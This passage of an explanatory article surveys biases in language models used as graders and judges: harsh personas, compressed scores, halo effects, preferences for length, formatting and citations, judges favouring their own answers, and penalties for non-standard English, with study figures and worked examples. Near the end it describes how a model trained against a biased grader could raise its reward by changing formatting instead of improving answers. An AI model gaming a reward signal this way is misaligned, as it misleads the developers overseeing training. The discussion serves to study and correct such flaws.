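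The models that failed did so in different ways, which MAE does not show. Gemma 3 27B had an MAE of 11.55 but gave no student zero on the first exam question, so it had lowered marks fairly evenly. GLM-4-32B had a smaller MAE, 9.66, but gave 273 students zero on that question, and about half of them still earned marks on the next. Adding marks back cannot correct these zeros, because the scores do not show which of the 273 students did better. Some graders also credited work in their written reasons that their scores did not reflect.

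The closed models, which are available only through their makers' services, became harsher but kept grading. Signed bias went from −1.65 to −4.25 for GPT-5.5, from −3.24 to −5.02 for Claude Opus 5 and from −0.82 to −2.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None passed the limit of 8 marks, but they made larger errors than before. GPT-5.5's error went from slightly smaller than the difference between two human markers to clearly larger.

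### When strictness seems to help

Habibullah and colleagues repeated the experiment on a machine learning exam from another course at the same university. The exam was worth about 65 marks and was taken by 1,038 students, and two human markers differed by 5.13 marks on average. The strict persona again increased the error of ten of the 17 open-weight models, with Llama 3.1 8B again giving everyone zero, but the other seven models improved.

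The strict persona moved most of the graders towards the human marks on this exam, instead of away from them, because most had started out too generous. With the neutral prompt, 15 of the 17 models were too generous, by as much as 14.89 marks, whereas none had been more than 1.68 marks too generous on the computer vision exam. The more generous a model had been, the more the strict persona tended to reduce its error. Leaving out the model that gave everyone zero, the correlation between a model's signed bias under the neutral prompt and the change in its MAE was −0.73.

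Three models show how this works. Each cell gives the value with the neutral prompt and then with the strict one.

| Model and exam | Signed bias | MAE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, computer vision | −2.70 → −14.91 | 4.50 → 14.91 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, machine learning | +10.44 → −1.55 | 11.12 → 5.58 |
| GPT-5.5, computer vision | −1.65 → −4.25 | 2.43 → 4.43 |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | +1.23 → −1.38 | 3.54 → 3.70 |
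| Qwen3-235B, computer vision | −3.56 → −7.24 | 4.09 → 7.32 |
| Qwen3-235B, machine learning | +3.73 → −3.39 | 5.40 → 5.18 |

The persona lowered Qwen3-Coder-30B's average by about 12 marks on both exams, and GPT-5.5's by about 2.6. This more than tripled Qwen3-Coder-30B's error on one exam and halved it on the other.

On the machine learning exam, the strict persona moved Qwen3-235B's signed bias from +3.73 to −3.39, so the average student lost about seven marks. Its MAE hardly changed because the grader ended up about as harsh as it had been generous. Habibullah and colleagues describe the model as indifferent to the persona, which fits its MAE but not its signed bias.

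On the same exam, the strict persona nearly eliminated Gemma 3 12B's signed bias, leaving it at +0.09, but the model's MAE was still 6.79, well above the difference between two human markers. The strict persona doesn't lower everyone's marks by the same amount, since its instructions single out incomplete and faulty work. With this persona, Qwen3-Coder-30B gave about 23 students a total mark of zero on that exam, while both human markers gave zero to only nine.

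The cancellation may also disappear when the exam changes. The strict persona worked for Gemma 3 12B on the machine learning exam but raised its MAE on the computer vision exam from 5.20 to 8.77. The lenient persona carries the same risk. On the machine learning exam, it made Gemini Flash-Lite 17.8 marks too generous, the only time a closed model passed the limit of usable grading. Habibullah and colleagues write that an effect that flips sign between exams can't be used to calibrate grading.

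A teacher needs human marks for some of the work to know whether a model is grading a new exam too harshly or too generously. The teacher can then use those marks to correct the model's scores, which is simpler than searching for a persona that cancels the error.

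## Marks that bunch together or copy one overall impression

A teacher can easily add back marks that a grader takes off everyone, but some errors differ from student to student. One of these is score compression, which takes marks from strong work and adds them to weak work. Suppose a grader follows this rule:

$$
\text{grader mark} = 60 + 0.5 \times (\text{human mark} - 60)
$$

A grader gives 70 to a student whose human mark is 80, and 50 to one whose human mark is 40. If the human marks average 60, the grader's signed bias is zero, so there is no overall severity to correct. Adding ten marks to every score would correct the first student's mark but raise the second's to 60, twenty marks too high.

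Halo reduces the differences between one student's scores on separate criteria. The table shows how each kind of error could affect two invented students' marks for argument and grammar, each out of 10.

| | Student A: argument, grammar | Student B: argument, grammar |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deserved scores | 8, 4 | 6, 2 |
| Severity: one mark off everything | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Compression: every score moves halfway to 5 | 6.5, 4.5 | 5.5, 3.5 |
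| Halo: every score moves halfway to the student's own average | 7, 5 | 5, 3 |

Compression cuts the gap between the two students' totals from four marks to two. Halo does not change the totals in this example, so it would not affect who passes, but neither student would see how much weaker their grammar is than their argument.

### How narrow the range is

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the distance of a typical mark from the average. Kucia and colleagues report it for the human marks and for those of Llama 3.1 70B, the model whose marks agreed best with the human ones. The table shows six of the ten scores they studied.

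| Score | Human marks | Model, short prompt | Model, full rubric |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single overall score | 1.01 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Cohesion | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Phraseology | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Grammar | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Organisation | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Content | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The model's marks were less spread out than the humans' on all ten scores, with both prompts. The full rubric restored much of the spread of the single overall score, but it narrowed the spread of every score on the essays that needed six scores. Reducing harshness also doesn't always reduce bunching. For grammar, the full rubric made the model slightly less harsh and reduced its MAE from 1.06 to 0.95, but the marks bunched more tightly and QWK fell from 0.20 to 0.16.

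Newer models also bunch their scores together. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 American school essays from 1 to 6. The models gave a 2, 3 or 4 in 97% of cases, compared with 85% for humans, and the standard deviation of the median model's scores was 0.62 times that of the human scores. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that humans scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that humans scored 1. Kimi-K2.6 compressed its scores like the others, even though its signed bias was only −0.01. *MAGIC* (2025) describes similar bunching in Gemma 3 12B's scores for separate qualities of essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test.

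### Bunching that comes from the human marks

Noise in the human marks makes even a perfect grader appear to compress its scores, and the effect can be large. Suppose a set of essays deserves marks averaging 60, with a standard deviation of 8, and a human marker adds random error with a standard deviation of 6. The human marks then have a standard deviation of 10, because the variances add (64 + 36 = 100), and only 64% of their variance reflects the quality of the essays.

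The essays that this marker gave 80 therefore deserve, on average, only 60 + 0.64 × 20, or about 73, so a perfect grader would appear to take seven marks off them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Comparing standard deviations has the same problem, because the perfect grader's would be 8 and the human marker's 10.

On a 1,000-point scale, the graders in Sunkavalli's audit scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Each of these essays had only one human score, so some of the difference must come from regression to the mean.

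Sunkavalli avoided the problem for the English essays by using one human's marks to sort them and comparing the graders' marks with the other human's. If the first marker happened to be generous to an essay, that didn't make the second more likely to be generous, so a perfect grader should show no compression in this test.

The graders compressed marks on two of the four sets of English essays. On both, all eleven graders were harsher on better essays, with a median shift of 0.72 points on a scale spanning 5 points and 3.28 on one spanning 12. There was no compression on the third set. On the fourth, which consisted of long narratives, the pattern reversed, and the graders tended to be more generous to stronger essays. A teacher therefore can't assume that a grader compresses marks on a particular assignment, or that it does so by a particular amount.

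Rangel and Davalos also grouped essays by a single human score, but noise is unlikely to explain all of their result. Human markers agree on that collection with a QWK of 0.745. If we treat this as the share of variance that reflects quality, a perfect grader would average about 5.2 on the essays that humans gave a 6 and about 1.5 on those they gave a 1. The models' averages of 4.00 and 2.15 were much closer to the middle. Some of the remaining difference may reflect the human markers' stronger preference for long essays, which would make the models look harsh on long essays and generous to short ones.

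### Telling the grader the usual spread of marks

If a grader avoids high and low marks, an obvious remedy is to tell it how common they should be. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) includes an essay-scoring prompt that an automatic optimiser wrote. The prompt gives the expected share of each score from 1 to 6 as about 2%, 2%, 10%, 52%, 28% and 6%, and adds that "the majority of essays should be scored a 4".

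A model that grades one essay per call can't use these figures as a quota, as a teacher with a pile of scripts could, because it has no record of the marks it has already given. It can only use them as a starting guess for each essay. If an essay could deserve either a 4 or a 6, the figures favour the 4. This is a sensible way to reduce average error, but it pulls uncertain marks towards the most common score, which can make the bunching worse.

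A marker can also match the usual spread without any ability to judge the work. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who awards those same marks in reverse order gets the average and the spread exactly right but ranks the essays backwards.

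Their experiment comes close to testing whether graders do something similar. Five models marked 55 scripts, each containing five short physics essays, and the researchers compared the models' marks with the average mark from five human markers. In one condition, the prompt included marking guidance and five other marked scripts, at the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the human marks. These examples showed the models what good and bad work looked like and where the marks usually fell. In the table, the MAE and rank correlation are for the average of the five models' marks.

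| | Average mark | Standard deviation | MAE | Rank correlation with humans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | | |
| Models without guidance or examples | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Models with guidance and five marked scripts | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The marked scripts removed most of the harshness, and MAE fell by three quarters. Guidance without the scripts had barely changed either. But the models were no better at putting the scripts in order, and their marks were now more tightly bunched than the humans'. (The 11.0 partly reflects differences in severity between the five models.)

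The models' MAE of 3.2 is lower than the average difference of 6.84 marks between two human markers, but the models may simply have learned where marks usually fall. The average of five people's marks varies little from script to script. A rough calculation from the human markers' spread and agreement suggests that giving every script a 66 would have produced an MAE of between 2 and 3.

This experiment shows that MAE can fall a lot without any visible improvement in how well the models judge essays. This doesn't establish that the models were unable to recognise good essays, because the human markers barely agreed on which essays were good. The average rank correlation between two human markers was only 0.05.

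The three final prompts that Corsi and colleagues chose for marking university assignments all stated the usual spread of marks, which had helped two of the three models. Even with these prompts, the standard deviation of the models' marks was only 0.46 to 0.83 times that of the human marks, depending on the model and university. On average, the models gave 11.6 marks more than humans did to work that humans had marked below 50, and 11.9 fewer to work that humans had marked 70 or above. Each assignment had only one human mark, so regression to the mean inflates both differences.

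A stated spread can also distort grades when a cohort is unusually strong or weak. Suppose students average 60 in a normal year, and the grader gives equal weight to that average and to the essay. A strong cohort that deserves an average of 68 gets 64, and a weak one that deserves 52 gets 56. The prompt has made the grader too harsh on the strong cohort and too generous to the weak one, although a check on a normal year's work would find no signed bias.

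It's also easy to state the wrong spread. Corsi and colleagues calculated theirs from assignments that students volunteered, which may not represent the whole cohort. They gave the models separate figures for each university, and the volunteered work averaged 68.0 at Cambridge and about 62.5 at the other two. A grader that relies on such figures could give the same essay a higher mark at Cambridge.

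### Warnings, grade bands and marked examples

A bias warning avoids the problem of stating the wrong spread. Corsi and colleagues warned the grader that language models tend to bunch marks in the middle and told it to use the full scale where the evidence supported it. The warning helped none of the three models and lowered the marks of two that were already too harsh. One possible reason is that the warning doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower a mark, so a grader about to award 62 can't tell from it whether the essay deserves 55 or 70.

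Another approach is to choose a grade band first, such as a First or an upper second, and then a mark within it. Claude Opus 4.6 did better when it marked this way, but the other two models did best with prompts that had them assess the work criterion by criterion. Choosing a band first cannot widen the range of marks if the grader puts most work in the same band. Even with this method, a ten-mark difference between two human marks corresponded to an average difference of only three marks from Claude, partly because Claude and the humans often disagreed about which work was better.

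More direct evidence supports using marked examples from both ends of the scale. The clinical images in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* were clocks drawn in a test for cognitive impairment and scored from 0 to 5. Adding the 30 scored examples raised GPT-5's accuracy on drawings with a correct score of 5 from 22% to 52%. Its accuracy on drawings with a correct score of 0 rose only from 35% to 41%.

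Without examples, GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 of the 100 drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 of the 100 that deserved a 4. The paper cites the second figure as evidence that GPT-5 could recognise the best drawings but avoided the top score. It may just as well have been unable to tell the two groups apart, in which case telling a grader to be bolder would not help, but showing it examples of each score might.

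### One impression, several scores

Similar scores on different criteria don't prove a halo effect, because people who argue well often write grammatically too. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the grader's severity and the criterion's difficulty. He then measured whether the differences between actual and predicted scores were correlated across criteria. This residual correlation is near zero if essays that score higher than predicted for argument are no more likely than others to score higher than predicted for grammar.

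The most direct remedy is to score each criterion in a separate call. Sunkavalli tested this with six of the cheaper models on 125 Portuguese essays. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. The model still reads the whole essay in each call, so a strong argument can affect the grammar score. This may explain why some correlation remained.

Separate calls are probably worth the cost when students will use the individual scores as feedback. However, Sunkavalli added this test after the planned analyses, and a lower correlation does not by itself show that the grammar scores became more accurate.

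It is less clear whether models show more halo than people. In the comparison that Sunkavalli had planned in advance, the average residual correlation was 0.26 for the models and 0.15 for trained human markers. But the models had scored Portuguese essays and the humans English ones, on different criteria. When the models scored the same English essays on the same criteria as the humans, the result reversed:

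| | Median model | First human marker | Second human marker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| English set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The human markers' residual correlations also changed, even though their marks stayed the same. They ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed the humans alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when he included the models. Because the measure depends so heavily on who else is in the analysis, he considers the question unresolved.

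## Preferences for length, formatting, confidence and familiar text

A grader may give an answer a higher score because it is long, has headings and bullet points, sounds confident, or reads like the grader's own writing, though no criterion mentions these features. These preferences are all forms of surface-feature bias.

Such bias is hard to detect in ordinary work, because long answers are often better answers. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that collecting more verdicts doesn't help. They model a grader's choice between answers A and B like this:

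$$
\text{log-odds of choosing A} = (q_A - q_B) + c\,(x_A - x_B) + k
$$

Here q is an answer's quality, x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, c is the grader's preference for elaboration, and k is its preference for whichever answer comes first. Adding one to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting one from c leaves every prediction unchanged, so the verdicts are equally consistent with elaborate answers being better and with the grader favoring them. Xu and colleagues collected 26 times as many comparisons, but this gave them no information about which explanation was true.

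Writing the same content twice, once with the feature and once without, cancels out quality and leaves only c and k. Showing the pair in both orders then separates c from k. On pairs like this, GPT-4o-mini always chose the elaborate version over the plain one, and the version in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and lists, over the one without it. But it penalised obvious filler, so it favoured apparent substance rather than the number of words.

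### How strong the preferences are

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five graders on pairs of answers with matching content, which an unbiased grader should call ties. The table shows the share of verdicts for one version minus the share for the other, so +1 means the grader always chose the Markdown or longer version. The longer answers averaged 178 words and the shorter ones 64, and the extra words were meant to add no new facts.

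| Grader | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting strongly influenced four of the five graders. The graders differed in whether they favoured long or short answers, so a prompt telling them all to stop favouring long answers would push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards short ones, which it already favoured.

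Markdown may be easier to read, but that probably doesn't fully explain why some graders prefer it so strongly. Soumik and a volunteer each compared the two versions of 30 answers and picked Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the graders picked it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time. The human sample was small, and the two people agreed on only about half the pairs, but the gap for the Gemini models is too large to be explained by that. The preference also depended on the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown every time for mathematics and had no preference in creative writing.

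Soumik found almost no preference for the answer in first position, at most 0.04 for any grader, but this test used two identical answers, where a tie is the obvious verdict. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared ordinary answers in both orders, and disagreement between the orders counted as a tie, its ties rose from 3% to 14%, so order still decided a fair number of its verdicts.

These tests date from spring 2025, and length preferences may have weakened since. Xu and colleagues found a strong preference for elaboration in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and very little in GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.8. However, they tested GPT-5.1 on only three sets of answers and Claude Opus 4.8 on only one.

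*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents JudgeBiasBench, a test collection built from pairs of answers that people have already ranked. For most biases, a language model rewrites the worse answer to add a misleading feature, such as formatting or a confident tone, and removes that feature from the better one. The benchmark measures the share of a grader's correct verdicts that become wrong after the change.

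Across 12 biases, that share was 35.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's figure for formatting alone was 22.1%. Prometheus 7B lost 42.4% of its correct verdicts even though it was trained specifically for grading.

The measure counts changes in one direction only, which makes the better graders look more biased than they are. Of Claude's 4,504 verdicts, 384 went from right to wrong and 291 went from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, a clear net shift towards the misleading answers.

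### Warning the grader, or having it check itself

The best evidence that prompts can help comes from Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B for seven biases, using 500 items per bias. For six of the biases, they measured how often the grader chose the correct answer when something might mislead it. For the seventh, order, they measured how often the grader gave the same verdict when they swapped the answers.

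The first method is a bias warning, which needs only one call. The plain prompt includes the general instruction to "avoid any potential bias", which the warning replaces with a description of one bias. The warning about citations says that fake references and academic jargon do not make an answer more correct, and that the grader should not penalise an answer for lacking citations or sounding unsure.

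The second method is self-critique, which works in three steps:

1. The grader chooses an answer using the plain prompt and gives no explanation.
2. The same model receives the question, the answers, its verdict and a definition of the bias. It reasons about whether the bias affected the verdict, and says no unless there is clear evidence.
3. The model receives its first verdict and this analysis, and chooses again.

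The table gives the results for the strongest and weakest of the three graders under the plain prompt.

| Possible source of bias | Claude: plain | Claude: warning | Claude: self-critique | Gemma: plain | Gemma: warning | Gemma: self-critique |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Length | .940 | .952 | .986 | .764 | .754 | .916 |
| Order | .874 | .856 | .918 | .837 | .864 | .878 |
| Claimed majority opinion | .954 | .968 | .974 | .902 | .958 | .962 |
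| Positive tone | .864 | .908 | .898 | .789 | .812 | .825 |
| Citations | .788 | .906 | .844 | .510 | .748 | .656 |
| Confident wording | .990 | .990 | .994 | .928 | .964 | .962 |
| Formatting | .976 | .968 | .984 | .912 | .908 | .956 |

The warning about citations had by far the largest effect of any warning. It raised Claude's accuracy from .788 to .906 and Gemma's from .510, no better than guessing, to .748. It also worked better than self-critique in all three models, perhaps because it comes before the grader's first verdict.

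Elsewhere, warnings did much less. Across the 21 combinations of model and bias, they raised the score 13 times, left it unchanged once and lowered it seven times. No loss exceeded nine items in 500, and most could be due to chance. But the formatting warning lowered accuracy slightly in all three models, so there is no sign that it helped. Citations account for two thirds of the total gain from warnings, and the average gain without them is 1.3 percentage points.

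Self-critique was more dependable, raising 20 of the 21 scores. The exception was gpt-oss-120b's score on order, which fell from .800 to .782. Excluding citations, the average gain from self-critique was 3.6 points. A trained bias detector from earlier research did worse as the critic, lowering accuracy in five of nine cases on the three biases that Yin and colleagues added.

Yin and colleagues asked Claude to look for "any systematic bias" without naming one. This partly tests whether any second look would catch more mistakes, whatever the critic was looking for. On length, this unspecific version scored .948, barely above the plain prompt's .940, while the version that named length reached .986. On order and tone, the unspecific version did at least as well as the specific one. The study does not include a second look that doesn't mention bias at all, which would be a useful comparison.

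### A cured grader and a suspicious one

The tests for citations, confidence and formatting are flawed because Yin and colleagues had a language model add the misleading feature to the wrong answer and also make the right answer plain or hesitant. In one item, the wrong answer cites an invented 2021 paper to support the claim that phones die if people charge them past 100%, while the right answer says only that nothing in particular happens.

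The citation is always in the wrong answer, so a grader that chose whichever answer had no citation would score 100%. An improvement from .788 to .906 therefore doesn't show whether Claude learned to ignore citations or became suspicious of them.

Finding out would require a second set of pairs in which the right answer has the citation. The table shows how three hypothetical graders would do, each right 80% of the time when neither answer has a citation.

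| Invented grader | Citation on wrong answer | No citations | Citation on right answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trusts citations | 55% | 80% | 95% |
| Ignores citations | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Distrusts citations | 95% | 80% | 55% |

The third grader has exchanged one bias for its opposite, but someone who saw only the first column would pick it. Yin and colleagues report only that column for their three new biases. Without the middle column, it is unclear how many of Gemma's errors with the plain prompt were related to citations.

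*The Silent Judge* (2025) uses a balanced design, swapping the labels between two answers so that each answer carries each label in turn. Its graders consistently favoured answers labelled 2025 over those labelled 1950, and answers labelled as human-written over those labelled as AI-written. Their written reasons never mentioned the label. This design measures a bias cleanly, but the results don't show whether a prompt removes the bias or reverses it.

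*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) comes closest to testing that. It tried increasingly strict prompts against rewarding citations, ending with one that required a tie when two answers had equivalent content. Under the strict prompts, commercial graders stopped giving wins to answers that only looked well sourced. When one answer was clearly wrong, they still judged correctly at least 93% of the time.

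Strict prompts push verdicts towards ties. This was a danger in closer cases, where both answers reached the right conclusion but one supported it better, because a tie is wrong if the better-supported answer should win. This matters for student essays, since many rubrics reward evidence. A warning about fake sources could lead the grader to take marks from a student who cites real and relevant ones.

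Other methods of removing a bias have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that attempts to remove a preference for length from reward models, which are graders that supply scores for training, can leave a model preferring short wrong answers to correct ones. Xu and colleagues subtracted the estimated effect of length from a grader's verdicts on machine-written summaries. People tended to rate longer summaries higher in this task, and after the correction the share of the best summaries that the ranking recovered fell from 0.52 to 0.43.

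In JudgeBiasBench, Zhou, Huang and colleagues retrained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples in which the worse answers had misleading features, such as good formatting or a confident tone. After retraining, such features overturned 10.8% of the model's correct verdicts, down from 26.9%. But the retrained model was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the altered pairs, in which the worse answer had been rewritten to include these features. A grader that ignored the features should do about equally well on both. The higher score on the altered pairs suggests that the model had started to treat the features as signs of a bad answer. The rewriting may also have made some pairs easier, though the same model scored ten points lower on the altered pairs before retraining.

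Warnings could plausibly make graders over-correct, and Yin and colleagues' results don't show whether they do. This would be easy to test by adding fake citations to right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Better agreement without less bias

Soumik also compared ways of improving the five graders. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. A combined method added scores on five criteria, ran each pair in both orders and declared a tie if the two verdicts differed. Soumik measured accuracy as agreement with human preferences on 400 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a widely used collection.

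The combined method raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. But Soumik measured the length preference separately and found that it mostly increased, so the gains in agreement don't show that bias fell.

| Grader | Agreement: plain → combined | Length preference: plain → combined |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .580 → .695 | −0.12 → +0.14 |
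| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .635 → .710 | +0.24 → +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .650 → .695 | +0.44 → +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | .650 → .657 | −0.04 → +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .660 → .655 | +0.40 → +0.32 |

Four of the five graders shifted towards preferring longer answers, including the three whose agreement improved most. Each length figure comes from only 50 pairs, so a change of 0.1 means little by itself. GPT-4o's change is harder to dismiss because it went from roughly neutral to a definite preference for longer answers. Soumik suggests that more elaborate prompts may lead graders to see longer answers as more thorough.

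Part of the gain in agreement may come from ties. In the human labels, 24% of the pairs were ties, compared with only 4% for Flash and Llama with the plain prompt. Declaring a tie when the two orders disagree raised their rates to 16% and 20%, closer to the human rate. Ties can't fully explain the gain, because GPT-4o's tie rate rose just as much with almost no gain in agreement, and Claude's fell from 24% to 12%.

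Reasoning first reduced the formatting preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but most of the preference remained. The combined method, which also includes reasoning, had the best agreement, but it left Gemini at 0.74 and raised Claude to 0.73. As Soumik describes them, none of these prompts told the grader to ignore formatting or length.

In one check, the graders showed little sign of over-correcting against long answers. In 25 further pairs, the short answer was a cut-down version of the long one, so the long one was more complete. The graders still chose the long answer at least 88% of the time with either the reasoning prompt or the combined method.

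Swapping the order of the answers helped on MT-Bench but hurt on LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Agreement with the correct label fell in all five models, by 1.5 points for Flash and 11.1 for GPT-4o. Much of the drop comes from ties, which the procedure records when the verdict depends on order. That is sensible when two answers may be equally good, but every LLMBar pair has a winner, so every tie counts as an error. Reasoning before giving a verdict did not reduce agreement on LLMBar, and it raised Claude's from .740 to .870.

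### Preference for a grader's own writing

A developer comparing several models may use one of them as the grader. That model may favour its own answers, but it may also have written the best ones, so counting how often it picks its own answers does not show bias.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, dealt with this by comparing answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10, and answers within a quarter of a point of each other counted as equal. Each of the 20 then judged its own answers against equal ones, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often a model chose itself both times, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when neither answer was its own:

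$$
\text{self-preference} = \text{rate of choosing itself} - \text{rate of choosing a given other model}
$$

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose itself 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest self-preference, −0.229, choosing its own answers much less often than the baseline. Eight models reliably favoured themselves and nine reliably favoured others.

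"Self-preference" may be the wrong name for what this measures. The baseline averages over the other models' answers, each used in turn as the given answer. It therefore corrects for how decisive a grader is, but not for which kinds of answer it prefers. A grader that prefers bullet points and also uses them would score well above zero even if it didn't recognise its own answers. The measure also relies on the two scoring models to define quality, so a grader can look biased just because it disagrees with them.

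Other evidence suggests that familiar style matters. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures a grader's preference for its own answers against the scores of three other graders, and reports that the style of the answers and the data used in the grader's later training both influence it. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) notes that the preference persists when the grader is not told who wrote each answer, so removing names does not eliminate it.

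Prompting has reduced self-preference somewhat. Yang and colleagues had four of the most self-preferring models choose the better answer on each of five criteria, then took the majority choice as the verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, and the models remained about as good at recognising clearly better answers. But LongCat's self-preference fell by 69.9%, while the average reduction for the other three was only 10% to 19%, depending on how the average is calculated. Asking for reasoning before the verdict sometimes increased self-preference slightly.

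*Breaking the Mirror* compared prompting with a method that changes the model's internal activity while it grades. The method outperformed the prompts and reversed up to 97% of the unjustified choices. It requires access to the model's internals, so a teacher using a commercial chatbot could not apply it.

Yin and colleagues found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 favours its own judgements, a bias that could make self-critique useless. They told the model either that the verdict under review was its own or that another model had given it, and the final accuracy differed by at most 0.8 percentage points.

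### When the scores train another model

A grader's small formatting preference does limited harm in a single comparison, because it decides only close cases. It can do more harm in training, where a model may find it easier to raise its scores by changing its formatting than by improving its answers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues warn that models may learn to exploit a grader's biases, but they do not test this by training a model against a biased grader.

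One can get an idea of the size of the effect from Soumik's measurements. In a common form of training, the model earns reward for high scores and pays a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. If two versions of an answer have the same quality and differ only in formatting, the best strategy for the model satisfies

$$
\text{new odds of formatting} = \text{old odds} \times e^{c/\beta}
$$

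where c is the grader's preference in log-odds and β is the weight of the penalty. A smaller β lets training change the model more. The table assumes that the model formats half its answers before training, that the rewards come from the grader's pairwise verdicts, and that there are no ties.

| Grader | Measured preference | Formatted answers after training, β = 1 | Formatted answers after training, β = 0.1 |
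|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4, plain prompt | 0.68 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning first | 0.49 | 75% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.10 | 55% | 88% |

With the heavier penalty, the trained model formats its answers about as often as the grader prefers formatted ones, and the reasoning prompt makes a visible difference. With the lighter penalty, the prompt makes no visible difference, because even the reduced preference leads the model to format almost everything. Even GPT-4o's slight preference for formatted answers, which win 55 times in 100 in a test of the grader, raises the trained model's share of formatted answers from 50% to 88%.

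This calculation simplifies real training, where a model may never reach the best strategy and formatting sometimes does make an answer better. But a developer who prompts a grader until its bias looks small still needs to check what the trained model does, for example by counting how often it uses headings and lists before and after training.

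## Lower marks for some ways of writing and some groups of writers

A preference for headings or long answers can affect any student's mark. Lower marks for grammar, slang or dialect mostly affect particular groups, such as students who write in a second language. These lower marks are group bias if the students' work is as good as everyone else's.

Two groups can have different average marks without any group bias. A gap can have three causes:

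- One group's work is better. For example, its essays contain stronger arguments.
- The rubric gives marks for something in which the groups differ, such as grammar, so it permits the penalty.
- The grader takes off marks for something the rubric excludes.

Only the last of these is group bias, although a grader can also apply a permitted penalty too harshly. Kucia and colleagues may have found this in Llama 3.1 70B, which marked English learners' grammar about a quarter of the scale lower than the human markers did.

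### One argument under two rubrics

Suppose two students make equally sound arguments that deserve 8 out of 10. One student's English has missing articles and odd prepositions, and the writing deserves 5. The other student grew up speaking English, and her writing deserves 8. A grader marks both essays for content only, then marks them again with content and writing weighted equally.

| | Second-language writer | Classmate |
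|---|---:|---:|
| Content only: deserved | 8 | 8 |
| Content only: given | 7 | 8 |
| Content and writing: deserved | 6.5 | 8 |
| Content and writing: given | 6 | 8 |

When only content counts, the whole one-mark gap is bias. The gap grows to two marks when writing counts too, but 1.5 of those are justified under the rubric. The other half mark is lost because the grader still gives the argument 7 instead of 8. This is a halo effect, and it penalizes the student twice for the same grammar mistakes. A teacher can't see this from the total mark and would need separate scores for argument and writing.

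Some language mistakes damage the content. If a missing "not" reverses a claim, a grader marking only content can reasonably take off marks, because a reader can't tell what the student meant. A rubric that asks for a "clear argument" leaves it unclear which mistakes should lose marks. The prompt could tell the grader to ignore mistakes unless they change or hide the meaning.

### The same answers in different styles

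Jadhav and colleagues tested whether models apply penalties that the rubric excludes. They wrote a correct answer in standard academic English to each of 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and essay writing. They then wrote three more versions of each answer, one with grammar and spelling errors, one in informal language ("u gotta subtract 5 from both sides"), and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers ("2x is becoming 8"). Two open models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored all 240 answers from 1 to 10.

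The prompt included a sentence about informal and non-standard English, and also told the models not to penalise "grammar, spelling, punctuation, or writing style". So if rewriting an answer left its content unchanged, any points it lost as a result were bias. The table shows the average loss for essays.

| Rewritten essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
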